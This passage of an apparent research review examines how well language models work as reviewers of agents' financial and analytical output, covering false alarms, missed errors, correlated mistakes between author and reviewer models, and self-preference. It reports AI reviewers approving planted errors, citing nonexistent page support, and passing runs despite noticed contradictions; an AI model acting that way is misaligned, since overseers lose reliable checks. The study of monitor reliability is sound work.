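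Other financial errors are visible in the trajectory. The Citibank agent's calculation gave −6, and the Caterpillar agent had retrieved both possible denominators. Both resemble errors that reviewers caught in the clinical and Amazon studies, although catching the Caterpillar error also requires knowing which denominator is right. The Amazon results probably apply best to financial agents that query a well-documented database, where the reviewer can be given criteria written for those tables. They apply less well to agents that read long filings.

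Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer with the same evidence and tools as their checking system would have been a stronger comparison. Running one reviewer on the same 357 answers, with and without access to the filing tables, would show how many of the 120 wrong answers it accepted had passed because it lacked evidence.

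## Missed errors and false alarms

Panda gave fourteen language models the same 105 sets of company accounts from the FinVerBench dataset and asked whether each contained an error. Nine of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found at least 98% of the errors but also flagged 95% to 100% of the accounts that had none. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, found every error and raised no false alarms, a difference that recall alone would not show.

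Of the 105 sets, 43 were clean and 62 contained one altered figure. The last row shows how the 15 fixed rules from Panda's verifier did on the same accounts:

| Reviewer | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision of flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 77.5% | 60.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% | 64.4% | 76.3% |
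| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 59.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% | 60.2% | 75.2% |
| Seven models that flagged everything | 100% | 100% | 59.0% | 74.3% |
| Fifteen fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% | 100% | 68.1% |

The seven models were MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and three GPT models (5.2, 5.4 and 5.5). They flagged every account as containing an error, so their verdicts could not distinguish accounts with errors from those without. Their precision was 59% only because 59% of the accounts contained an error.

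F1 combines precision P and recall R into one score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but it doesn't count correct work that the reviewer leaves unflagged. A reviewer that flags everything in this sample has a precision of 0.5905 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 1.181 / 1.5905, or about 74%. The fixed rules were useful, finding half of the errors with no false alarms, but their F1 was only 68%, lower than that of seven useless reviewers.

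### Why models flagged clean accounts

Panda read the explanations that GPT-4.1 gave for its 41 false alarms. In 39 of them, the model's arithmetic was correct and the gap it found was real but not an error. In the Cisco case described earlier, the model added the visible items to get $18.2 billion, compared this with the stated total of $35.0 billion, and treated the omitted items as a mistake. A calculator would not have helped, since it would only have confirmed the gap.

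GPT-4.1 passed two clean sets of accounts, UPS's and Berkshire Hathaway's, whose visible items happen to add up approximately. It described Berkshire's accounts as "internally consistent within the level of detail given". None of its 41 false alarms included a similar qualification about the level of detail, though the Cisco accounts needed one.

The prompt probably encouraged the mistake, because its checklist included whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, which they do not for Cisco. The prompt also had an instruction to flag only genuine errors, but most models wrongly treated the failed check as one. Panda wrote another version of the prompt that warns about omitted items but did not test it. The checklist is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean set under two prompts that had no checklist.

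Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 100% recall with no false alarms, but some of its explanations pointed to odd decimals that the test had introduced. Panda's program changed figures by a percentage, which could turn $532 million into $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, recall fell to 79%, still with no false alarms. The test included only 43 clean accounts, so finding no false alarms is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 8.2%.

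Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged everything, even though they are newer than Sonnet 4 and come from the same company. An organisation that has tested its reviewer on clean work would need to repeat the test after upgrading the model.

### Telling the reviewer that correct work is common

A different experiment shows how much the prompt can matter. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, had models review backtests, which are trials of a trading strategy on past data. They wrote 48 pairs. One member of each pair had a flaw, such as look-ahead, and the other used the same strategy, dates and coding style without the flaw. DeepSeek V4 Flash reviewed the code under three prompts:

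| Prompt | Flaws found (of 48) | Clean backtests flagged (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Look for flaws | 35 | 45 |
| Look for flaws, with a list of eight types | 48 | 10 |
| The same list, with a note that clean backtests are common | 48 | 0 |

With no list, the model flagged more clean backtests than it found flaws. In most of its false alarms, it mistook a safeguard for a flaw. In one, it reported unrealistic trading costs but cited the line of code that charged realistic ones. It also missed nearly all the cases in which the author had prepared the data using the whole period, including the part reserved for testing. Adding the list fixed this, and adding the note about clean backtests then removed the remaining false alarms. Better instructions therefore increased recall and reduced false alarms, although the two often rise together.

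The note did not work for every model. GPT-4o mini received the same prompt and found all 48 flaws, but it also flagged 38 of the 48 clean backtests. GPT-4.1 mini found all 48 flaws and flagged 8 clean backtests. DeepSeek raised no false alarms when assigned the role of "auditor", but as a "risk manager" it raised six and missed two flaws.

Filtering by the model's stated confidence would not have solved the false-alarm problem. Of the verdicts on clean backtests with a confidence above 0.85, 35% were false alarms.

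These results make it plausible, but don't prove, that Panda's untested prompt would reduce false alarms on company accounts. Ulesov and colleagues used small, cheap models and synthetic code, and the flaws were easy to find once the model had the list. If errors were subtler, a note that most work is correct might lead the reviewer to fail to flag some of them.

### Errors in long documents

The accounts in FinVerBench are short, while real financial documents can run to tens of thousands of words. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, built a test called FinED-Bench from 973 documents, mostly Chinese, including research reports, insurance contracts and prospectuses. They inserted 4,123 errors of 15 types, which fall into three groups:

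- General knowledge errors, such as the date 31 April.
- Financial knowledge errors, such as calling the sale of new shares "debt financing".
- Reasoning errors, such as growth of 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in the table.

The reviewing model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error. GPT-4o did best among the models on the main test. For comparison, two second-year finance students reviewed a sample of 100 documents:

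| Group of errors | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o F1 | Students' recall | Students' precision | Students' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78.8% | 39.2% | 52.3% | 60.6% | 83.3% | 70.2% |
| Financial knowledge | 52.4% | 43.2% | 47.4% | 44.7% | 85.0% | 58.6% |
| Reasoning | 57.4% | 28.4% | 38.0% | 44.0% | 84.6% | 57.9% |

In every group, GPT-4o found a larger share of the errors than the students did. The students still had a higher overall F1 (63.6%, compared with 48.3% for GPT-4o) because about five in six of their flags were right, while fewer than two in five of GPT-4o's were.

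The scoring somewhat understates how useful GPT-4o's flags would be to an analyst, because a flag on the right sentence counts as wrong if it names the wrong type of error. For example, GPT-4o flagged the phrase "square meters per day" but called it a format error, while the answer key listed a unit error. An analyst would have fixed the sentence either way. Other flags were mistaken. GPT-4o objected to the year in a sentence about a company's first-quarter 2025 report, probably because its training data ended earlier. However, GPT-4o also wrote the inserted errors and helped filter them, which may have raised its score.

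Scores fell sharply on longer documents. The best F1 of any model was about 58% to 60% on stock and industry research reports, which are short, but 16.7% on company bylaws, 14.8% on prospectuses for share listings and 9.5% on bond prospectuses. Regulatory documents were an exception, at 50%. The document types also differ in subject and style, so length may not be the only cause.

Asking about one type of error at a time did not help overall. Across five model configurations, it raised average recall from 28.5% to 36.7% but cut precision from 36.9% to 15.8%. A model told to look only for calculation errors seems more inclined to report one.

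The models in this study are old. FinED-Bench tested the GPT models on its main test in May 2025. The newest model it reports, GPT-5, found half of the errors in a separate set of 56 English documents, with an F1 of 53.4%. The sharp drop in performance with length may have shrunk since then, but FinED-Bench has no results for 2026 models.

### A reviewer that approved planted errors

Some reviewing models fail in the opposite way and approve almost everything. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a spreadsheet of information that a researcher had copied from ten documents about health and urban planning. They gave the model five documents at a time and told it to compare each row with its source.

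On the original spreadsheet, the model reported that the work was accurate and suggested 53 small changes, of which the researchers thought 12 might add something. The researchers then planted 39 errors and asked again:

| Planted error | Planted | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 7 | 0 |
| Entries swapped between columns | 8 | 0 |
| Entries swapped between documents | 10 | 0 |
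| Unrelated sentence inserted | 4 | 1 |

The model stated that nine of the wrong dates were correct and approved three of the unrelated sentences. For two of those sentences, it cited page numbers in documents that did not contain them, which a reader would discover only by checking the cited pages. A person reading this feedback would probably have trusted the spreadsheet more than before, even though the model had found only 5% of the errors.

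The trial tested one model on ten documents in autumn 2024. Stewart-Evans and colleagues deliberately used simple prompts and gave the model several documents at once, so a more careful set-up might have caught more errors. Still, the result shows that few flags can mean either good work or a poor reviewer. The same model can also err in different directions on different material. In the test by Guan and colleagues, the ordinary reviewer accepted 120 of 190 wrong agent answers, but it tended to reject correct answers on their other sets of financial questions.

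### Results with late-2026 models

Newer models do much better on at least one kind of financial review. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, tested four models in October 2026 on 300 synthetic credit memos of about 1,100 words each. The reviewer checked every memo against six requirements, for example that every mention of the approved credit limit gives the same amount. That makes 1,800 separate checks, of which 664 involved a defect and 1,136 did not. These are the results when one model handled all six requirements in a single call:

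| Model | Recall | False alarm rate | Flags that would be right if 2% of checks had a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% | 16.0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% | 4.7% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% | 1.3% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% | 0% | 100% |

Haiku 5.5 was more likely to miss a contradiction when the memo included a plausible explanation for it. One memo listed the applicant's monthly income as NT$37,000 but used NT$31,700 in the affordability test, with a note that overtime had been deducted. The explanation sounds reasonable but contradicts other facts in the memo. Haiku 5.5 caught 95% of plain contradictions and 79% of those with an explanation. Sonnet 5.5 caught every contradiction of both kinds.

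Qwen3.5 9B, the smallest model, flagged 56% of the correct ratios of credit limit to income because it treated a ratio rounded to one decimal place as wrong. These false alarms resemble GPT-4.1's on Cisco, since the difference it flagged was real but harmless.

A recall of 82.5% also looks less impressive when results are counted by memo. Haiku 5.5 caught every defect in 174 (62%) of the 279 memos that had at least one, while Sonnet 5.5 did so in 275 (99%).

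Sonnet 5.5's result is strong evidence that a late-2026 model can check a short document for contradictions, but it provides little evidence about harder kinds of review. Liu used only defects that a program can verify from the memo itself, and left out omissions, conflicts with outside sources and questions of judgement. Unlike the Cisco accounts, the memos contain everything the reviewer needs for each check. Sonnet 5.5 might handle those accounts well, but Panda's tests ended in May 2026 and don't include it.

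Another recent study, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, covers research papers, which involve more judgement. Most systems it tested, including GPT-5.5, had a "false-positive rate" below 10% on papers without injected errors. This rate is the share of a system's flags that a panel judged clearly false, so it is not comparable with the false alarm rates above. GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on 15 machine-learning papers, or almost nine per paper, and the panel rejected 12 of them (9%). With a more structured prompt, it raised 69 flags and the panel rejected 9, so the number of false flags fell but the rate rose to 13%.

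The study also illustrates that a "clean" document, such as a published paper or investment memo without an injected error, still has weaknesses that a reviewer may fairly point out. Counting every flag on such a document as a false alarm would overstate the reviewer's mistakes.

### How many flags are right

Errors are much rarer in practice than in most of these tests. In the investment memos that Luo and colleagues checked, between 1.2% and 1.8% of claims contradicted the official documents. Suppose that a reviewer reads 10,000 claims of which 1.3%, or 130, are wrong, and that it has the 79% recall of Claude Sonnet 4 on rounded accounts. The outcome then depends on the false alarm rate, for which the table assumes two values:

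| | False alarm rate of 5% | False alarm rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 103 | 103 |
| Correct claims flagged | 494 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 68% |
| Wrong claims not flagged | 27 | 27 |
| Error rate among unflagged claims | 0.29% | 0.28% |

An analyst finds the same 103 errors either way, but has to check 597 flags in the first case and 152 in the second. With p for the share of claims that are wrong, R for recall and F for the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

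pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

When errors are rare, better recall hardly raises the share of flags that are right. If the reviewer caught all 130 errors but still had a false alarm rate of 5%, only 21% of its flags would be right. At 79% recall, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1% for half of the flags to be right.

The picture is different for someone who relies on the claims that the reviewer did not flag. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among them as

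p(1 − R) / (1 − b),

where b is the share of claims that the reviewer flags. Since b is small in both columns, the result depends almost entirely on recall. Review cuts the error rate from 1.3% to just under 0.3% whether the false alarm rate is 5% or 0.5%. False alarms mainly cost the analyst time, although an analyst who finds that five flags in six are wrong may stop reading them carefully.

If a single memo has 50 claims, all correct, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92% when the false alarm rate is 5% per claim and 22% when it is 0.5%.

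Panda's test cannot show which column applies to Claude Sonnet 4. If the model's true false alarm rate were 5%, it would have an 11% chance of passing all 43 clean sets (0.95⁴³ ≈ 0.11). Lowering the 8.2% limit to 0.5% by the same method would require about 760 clean sets with no false alarms. The 79% recall was measured on whole sets of accounts, and recall on individual claims in a memo could be higher or lower.

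Liu's results allow a similar calculation with measured rates. If 1.3% of claims are wrong, about 45% of Haiku 5.5's flags would be right. Sonnet 5.5 raised no false alarms in 1,136 checks, which puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 0.34%. Even at that limit, about 80% of its flags would be right. These figures are based on the assumptions that the six checks on each memo are independent and that performance on short synthetic memos carries over to real ones.

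The false alarm rate can fall from 5% to nearly 0.5% in at least one narrow task. *FormaFin* (2026) describes a system that checks answers to questions about covenants, the conditions attached to a loan. A small model turns each clause into a formula, and a program flags answers that differ from the formula's result. The program flagged about 5% of correct answers. On clauses where two such models produced equivalent formulas, it flagged at most 0.8% of correct answers and still caught 94.4% to 99.7% of wrong ones. Those clauses covered 89% of the questions. Most claims in an investment memo are harder to turn into a formula than covenants are.

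### Weighing misses against false alarms

A reviewer's settings can trade one kind of mistake for the other, and the right balance depends on what each costs. Liu writes the expected cost of mistakes per check as

E = p(1 − R)m + (1 − p)Fc,

where m is the cost of a missed defect and c is the cost of a false alarm. Liu used this to compare a single reviewer with a team of three copies of the same model, each of which checked two of the six requirements. For Haiku 5.5, the team raised recall from 82.5% to 87.7% and the false alarm rate from 1.3% to 2.5%. It is the cheaper choice only if

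m/c > (increase in F / increase in R) × (1 − p)/p.

In Liu's memos, where 37% of checks involved a defect, using the team is worthwhile if a miss is more than 0.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 2% of checks involved a defect, a miss would have to be about 11 times as harmful as a false alarm. These estimates are rough because the increases in the detection and false-alarm rates are small and uncertain.

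Running the single reviewer three times gave better results than the team. With Haiku 5.5, flagging an item when at least two of the three runs flagged it gave a recall of 84.3% and a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Flagging it when any run did raised recall to 92.9% and the false alarm rate to 2.9%. At a defect rate of 2%, the two-out-of-three rule has the lowest expected loss until a miss is between 15 and 55 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the model. Above that threshold, it is better to follow up every item that any run flagged. An analyst checking a figure that could change an investment decision may well be above the threshold, while someone tidying a routine internal summary probably isn't.

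## When the author and the reviewer make the same mistake

Running one reviewer several times, as Liu did, helps with errors that the model catches only on some runs. It doesn't help with errors that the model misses every time, and a second model may miss those too.

How much a second check adds depends on how far its misses overlap with those of the first. Suppose that two checks each miss a share m of errors. They could be two reviewing models, or an agent's own recheck followed by a review. If the misses are independent, both checks miss m² of the errors. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, both checks miss

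m² + ρm(1 − m).

The formula follows from scoring each check 1 for an error it misses and 0 for an error it catches. Each check's scores have mean m and variance m(1 − m), and the covariance between the two checks' scores is the share of errors that both checks miss minus m². The correlation is this covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging that equation gives the formula.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 30% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
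|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% |

With miss rates of 30% and a correlation of 0.5, the second check misses 65% of the errors that got past the first (19.5 / 30), instead of 30%. Correlation increases joint misses by a larger factor when each check has a low miss rate. At miss rates of 10%, the same correlation makes joint misses 5.5 times as common as they would be if the checks were independent.

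Two reviewers can have correlated misses without being alike. Suppose half of all errors are so easy that every reviewer catches them, and each reviewer misses 60% of the rest at random. Each reviewer then misses 30% of all errors, but 18% get past both, a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses.

The agent and the reviewer may make the same mistake because they lack the same knowledge, or because the reviewer favours text that resembles its own. The reviewer may also find the agent's account persuasive and accept something it would otherwise have rejected. Asking the reviewer the same question without showing it the agent's answer can help separate these causes. If the reviewer gets it wrong, it probably lacks the knowledge. If it gets the question right but then passes the agent's wrong answer, the more likely cause is the agent's framing or the reviewer's preference for text like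 its own.

### Shared gaps in knowledge

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can mark answers to questions they cannot answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions. In one, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 2023. She pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year, an average of $10,500 a year, so her expense for the nine months to December 2023 is $7,875. An agent might report the $3,000 she had paid by then. A reviewer that also confused payments with expenses would have no reason to object.

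The researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning and collected answers to all 200 from six models. Human experts marked the 1,200 answers, and the researchers left out the 14% that had no clear verdict. Five of the models then marked the answers as correct or incorrect. The table gives their agreement with the experts as Cohen's κ, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Each reviewer worked with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, or with an expert's:

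| Reviewer | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: expert's | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own | Could not answer: expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
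| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every reviewer did worse on the questions it could not answer itself, and most did little better than chance on them. Agreement on those questions rose sharply once the reviewer had an expert's answer, so the reviewers mostly lacked knowledge, though the questions may also be harder to mark. These models date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly. Newer models can presumably answer more of them, so the problem would remain only on harder questions.

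Two models that lack the same knowledge could still give different wrong answers, and comparing the answers would reveal that at least one was wrong. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

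The 60% cannot be used as the correlation ρ in the formula, because ρ depends on whether two models get the same questions wrong, while the 60% describes the answers they give when both are wrong.

More accurate models were more likely to agree on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this, since two good models would both give the right answer and the key would mark both wrong. But Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

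similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The correction matters because accurate models often agree even when they are not alike. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. The measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that favour different wrong options count as disagreeing.

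### Preference for familiar text

A reviewer might also pass a wrong answer because it reads like something the reviewer would have written. On average, the reviewers in Krumdick and colleagues' study passed more wrong answers when marking their own work than other models' work. The gap was largest when they had no reference answer or used their own, and smaller when they had one from an expert.

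Goel and colleagues found that the preference extends to other models that resemble the reviewer. Nine reviewing models marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama got 51% right and the smaller Qwen 41%. The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the reviewer averaged 0.84 across the nine reviewers. Accuracy explains some of this, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it.

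Shared mistakes can produce the same pattern as a liking for familiar style, so neither result proves that reviewers have that liking. Kim and colleagues took one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key and scored the other models against it. No model read another's text, so style could not affect the scores. The scores were still too high for models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake.

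Reviewing models can also appear to favour their own model family because of the mix of errors they review. Ghafouri's reviewing models had a detection rate 10 percentage points lower for errors in runs by agents from their own family. The difference disappeared after accounting for the type of error.

Current models show something similar on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. The test series includes graphic design and the planning of research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). On tasks like these, a model that lacks knowledge of what makes a research plan good will write a weak plan and fail to recognise a better one. This shared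 gap in knowledge could explain the preference just as well as a bias towards its own writing.

Studies that use one model to grade another are open to the same doubt. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that AI reviews of journal articles beat those of well-paid experts on every measure King and Worthington could construct. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) points out that ChatGPT did some of the judging, comparing human reviews with those of Claude Opus, and that other researchers have criticised this method because AI models think alike. King and Worthington also asked former editors, so their result doesn't depend on ChatGPT alone, though Li doubts that the editors read the papers closely enough to judge. Results vary when researchers judge reviews of their own papers. In one study that Li cites, they rated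 human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In another, they preferred the AI reviews on more criteria than they preferred the human ones.

### The influence of the agent's account

A reviewer can repeat the agent's mistake even when it has the knowledge to avoid it. In an early test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a problem it could solve alone.

Reviewers sometimes repeat a wrong number without treating it as a serious fault. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a test in which five numbers in the text of a research paper contradicted the rest of the paper. For every reviewing model, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the scores fell only slightly. *PaperAnchor* concludes that the reviewers can see the errors, but some may only have copied them, since the count includes numbers repeated in a review's summary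 of the paper. Either way, a system that accepted work based on the score would let the wrong numbers through.

Ghafouri found clearer cases of a reviewer noticing an error and passing the run anyway. In nine of 40 explanations for accepting a run, the reviewer acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. These reviewers already knew enough to reject the run. An instruction to fail any run with such a contradiction might have led them to do so, though the study did not test one.

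Several reviewers can also make the same mistake because they have all read the same misleading material. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (December 2026) reported that nine AI systems had unanimously recommended a paper that a conference had rejected. The case comes from *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Each system acted as the official who decides on a paper after reading its reviews. All nine recommended acceptance after reading reviews by other models, but most recommended rejection when they had the human reviews of the same paper.

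The nine verdicts were therefore much weaker evidence than nine separate readings of the paper would have been. All nine systems contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of the submissions tested with AI reviews and 5.8% with human reviews. Some difference would arise even if both sets of reviews were equally good, because the conferences had based their decisions on the human ones. Conferences also sometimes make the wrong decision.

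### Changing the reviewing model

Organisations can easily choose a reviewer from a different company than the agent's, and Kim and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of the benefit. In their set of 349 models, two models of average accuracy would give the same wrong answer on about 54% of the questions both got wrong if they shared a company and architecture, and on about 40% if they shared neither. The change is therefore worth making, but agreement remains far above the 13% expected by chance. In the set of 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points.

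Models sold under different brands may also be the same underlying model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two.

The second model's ability matters too. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 scientific and medical journals. With one flaw injected into each article's methods or statistics, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Specialised training does not ensure a better reviewer. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, had a paired discrimination of 0.73 in Ghafouri's test, compared with 0.81 for the general model. MedGemma also missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the other five reviewers caught.

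Ability and independence can pull in opposite directions. If two checks have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the share of errors that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Suppose the first check misses 30% of errors. If a second check also misses 30%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, 19.5% of errors go undetected. A weaker second check that misses 50%, but independently of the first, leaves 15% undetected. An organisation can only find out which kind of reviewer it has by testing both models on the same known errors and counting the ones that both miss.

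### Answering before reading

Reviewing in a fresh session removes the agent's earlier reasoning from the reviewer's input but does not change the model's knowledge. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, models marked their own answers in separate calls, which amounts to a fresh session, and still passed more of their own mistakes than of other models' mistakes. The study did not compare this with marking in the original session, so it did not measure the benefit of a fresh session. Ghafouri found that an agent's reasoning can make misreported values harder to detect, which suggests there is some benefit.

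A more demanding version is to have the reviewer work out its own answer before it reads the agent's. Krumdick and colleagues ran the closest test of this, giving each reviewer its own answer as a reference. This brought no consistent gain when the reviewers marked single answers. When they had to choose the correct one of two answers, it raised agreement with the experts for all five reviewers on questions they could answer, by 0.04 to 0.22. On questions they could not answer, the reviewers were judging against their own wrong answers, and agreement fell for four of the five, including GPT-4o, which dropped from 0.30 to 0.16.

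The method is therefore most useful when the reviewer disagrees with the agent. Suppose that each gets 30% of questions wrong, and that they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, as in Kim and colleagues' first set of questions:

| | Independent mistakes | Mistakes with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 59.5% |
| Same wrong answer | 5.4% | 11.7% |
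| Different answers | 45.6% | 28.8% |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 9.9% | 16.4% |

Checking whether the author's and reviewer's answers match would cut the error rate from 30% to about 10% if their mistakes were independent, but only to about 16% with the correlation between them. Open questions allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice ones, so accidental matches may be rarer in practice.

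Krumdick and colleagues tested only answers from memory, but a reviewer of financial analysis can also search the filings and calculate with code. In the Walmart case, a reviewer that started from the question might query the correct table and find a rise where the agent reported a fall. A reviewer that recalculated from the figures the agent chose would get the same wrong answer. The Caterpillar case is harder because a reviewer that also divided by the company's total revenue would get the same 19.1%.

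### Supplying a reference answer

A correct reference answer improved agreement with the experts more than any other remedy Krumdick and colleagues tested. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.81 on questions it could not answer. Even the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the experts more when it had their answers than GPT-4o did without them.

A model can write the reference, but someone should check it. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five reviewers was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had verified, and 0.69 with an answer that an expert had written. A reference with a deliberate mistake lowered agreement to 0.21, which was worse than the result with a reference from an unrelated question. GPT-4 had written the original reference answers for the 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning, and the researchers found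 that 15 of those answers were wrong or badly reasoned.

Writing, cleaning and verifying each finance question and its answer took about an hour. An hour is reasonable for a question agents will answer every quarter, such as how to calculate a particular ratio, but for a new question it would mean doing much of the agent's work by hand.

### Adding more reviewers

Additional reviewers can find many more errors if someone follows up every flag. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up when someone follows up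 every flag.

Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review papers. Together, the models failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This measure doesn't count valid points that only the models raised, and published reviews don't list every fault in a paper. Still, the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated with one another as those of human reviewers, and all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans.

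A simple model illustrates how eight reviewers can be worth so few. If n reviewers have scoring errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average score is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers and an assumed correlation of 0.3, this gives about 2.6. However many more reviewers join, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

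When the reviewing models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human reviewers' ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the models had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

The two studies differ mainly in the reviewers' tasks. Litvak's systems had to find specific errors, and it was enough for one of them to succeed. The models in the conference study also had to rate whole papers, and averaging their ratings cannot remove a mistake that most of them share. Checking the claims in an investment memo is closer to Litvak's task, while judging whether its conclusion is sound is closer to rating a paper.

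Majority voting can make a shared weakness worse. Ghafouri's six reviewers caught 84% of the injected errors on average. If each reviewer had caught errors at that rate and missed them independently, a majority of at least four would have caught about 94%, but the majority caught only 87%. Combining all six still raised paired discrimination to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the strongest reviewer alone. For misreported clinical values, the average reviewer caught 49% and a majority caught 35%, because most of the reviewers missed the same ones. Following up whenever at least one reviewer flagged an error would have caught more of these errors than the vote did, but with more false alarms.

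## Combining model review with rules and human judgement

Reviewing models tend to miss the same errors, so a different kind of check may help more than another model. Guan and colleagues built FinVerify, a checking system in which a language model turns an agent's answer into a structured record, and code then applies fixed rules to decide whether the answer passes.

### How FinVerify reaches a verdict

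The system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question, the evidence and the agent's work. It identifies the measure the question asks for, the agent's calculation and any decision date. For each figure in the calculation, it copies a supporting quotation and records the period, unit, scale, company and accounting basis.
2. A program discards any quotation that is absent from the evidence or does not contain the figure. A figure without a valid quotation cannot pass the source check.
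3. Fixed rules choose which checks to run. Every numerical claim gets a source check. A date check runs only if there is a decision date, and a definition check only if the question or a list of standard definitions supplies a formula. Other rules trigger checks on the arithmetic and on whether the figures are comparable.
4. Each check passes, fails or reaches no result. The system accepts the answer only if every chosen check passes. It rejects the answer if any check proves a violation, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

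Missing evidence leads to an undecided verdict because it does not prove a figure is wrong. A pass on one check cannot make up for a failure on another, so an answer with correct arithmetic still fails if it relies on a document published after the decision date.

Each agent answer in Snorkel AI's dataset contains several claims, so it needs more preparation. Several model calls list the facts the question requires, extract the agent's claims and match them to tables in the companies' annual reports. The system also rejects an answer that leaves out a required claim.

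### The consistency test

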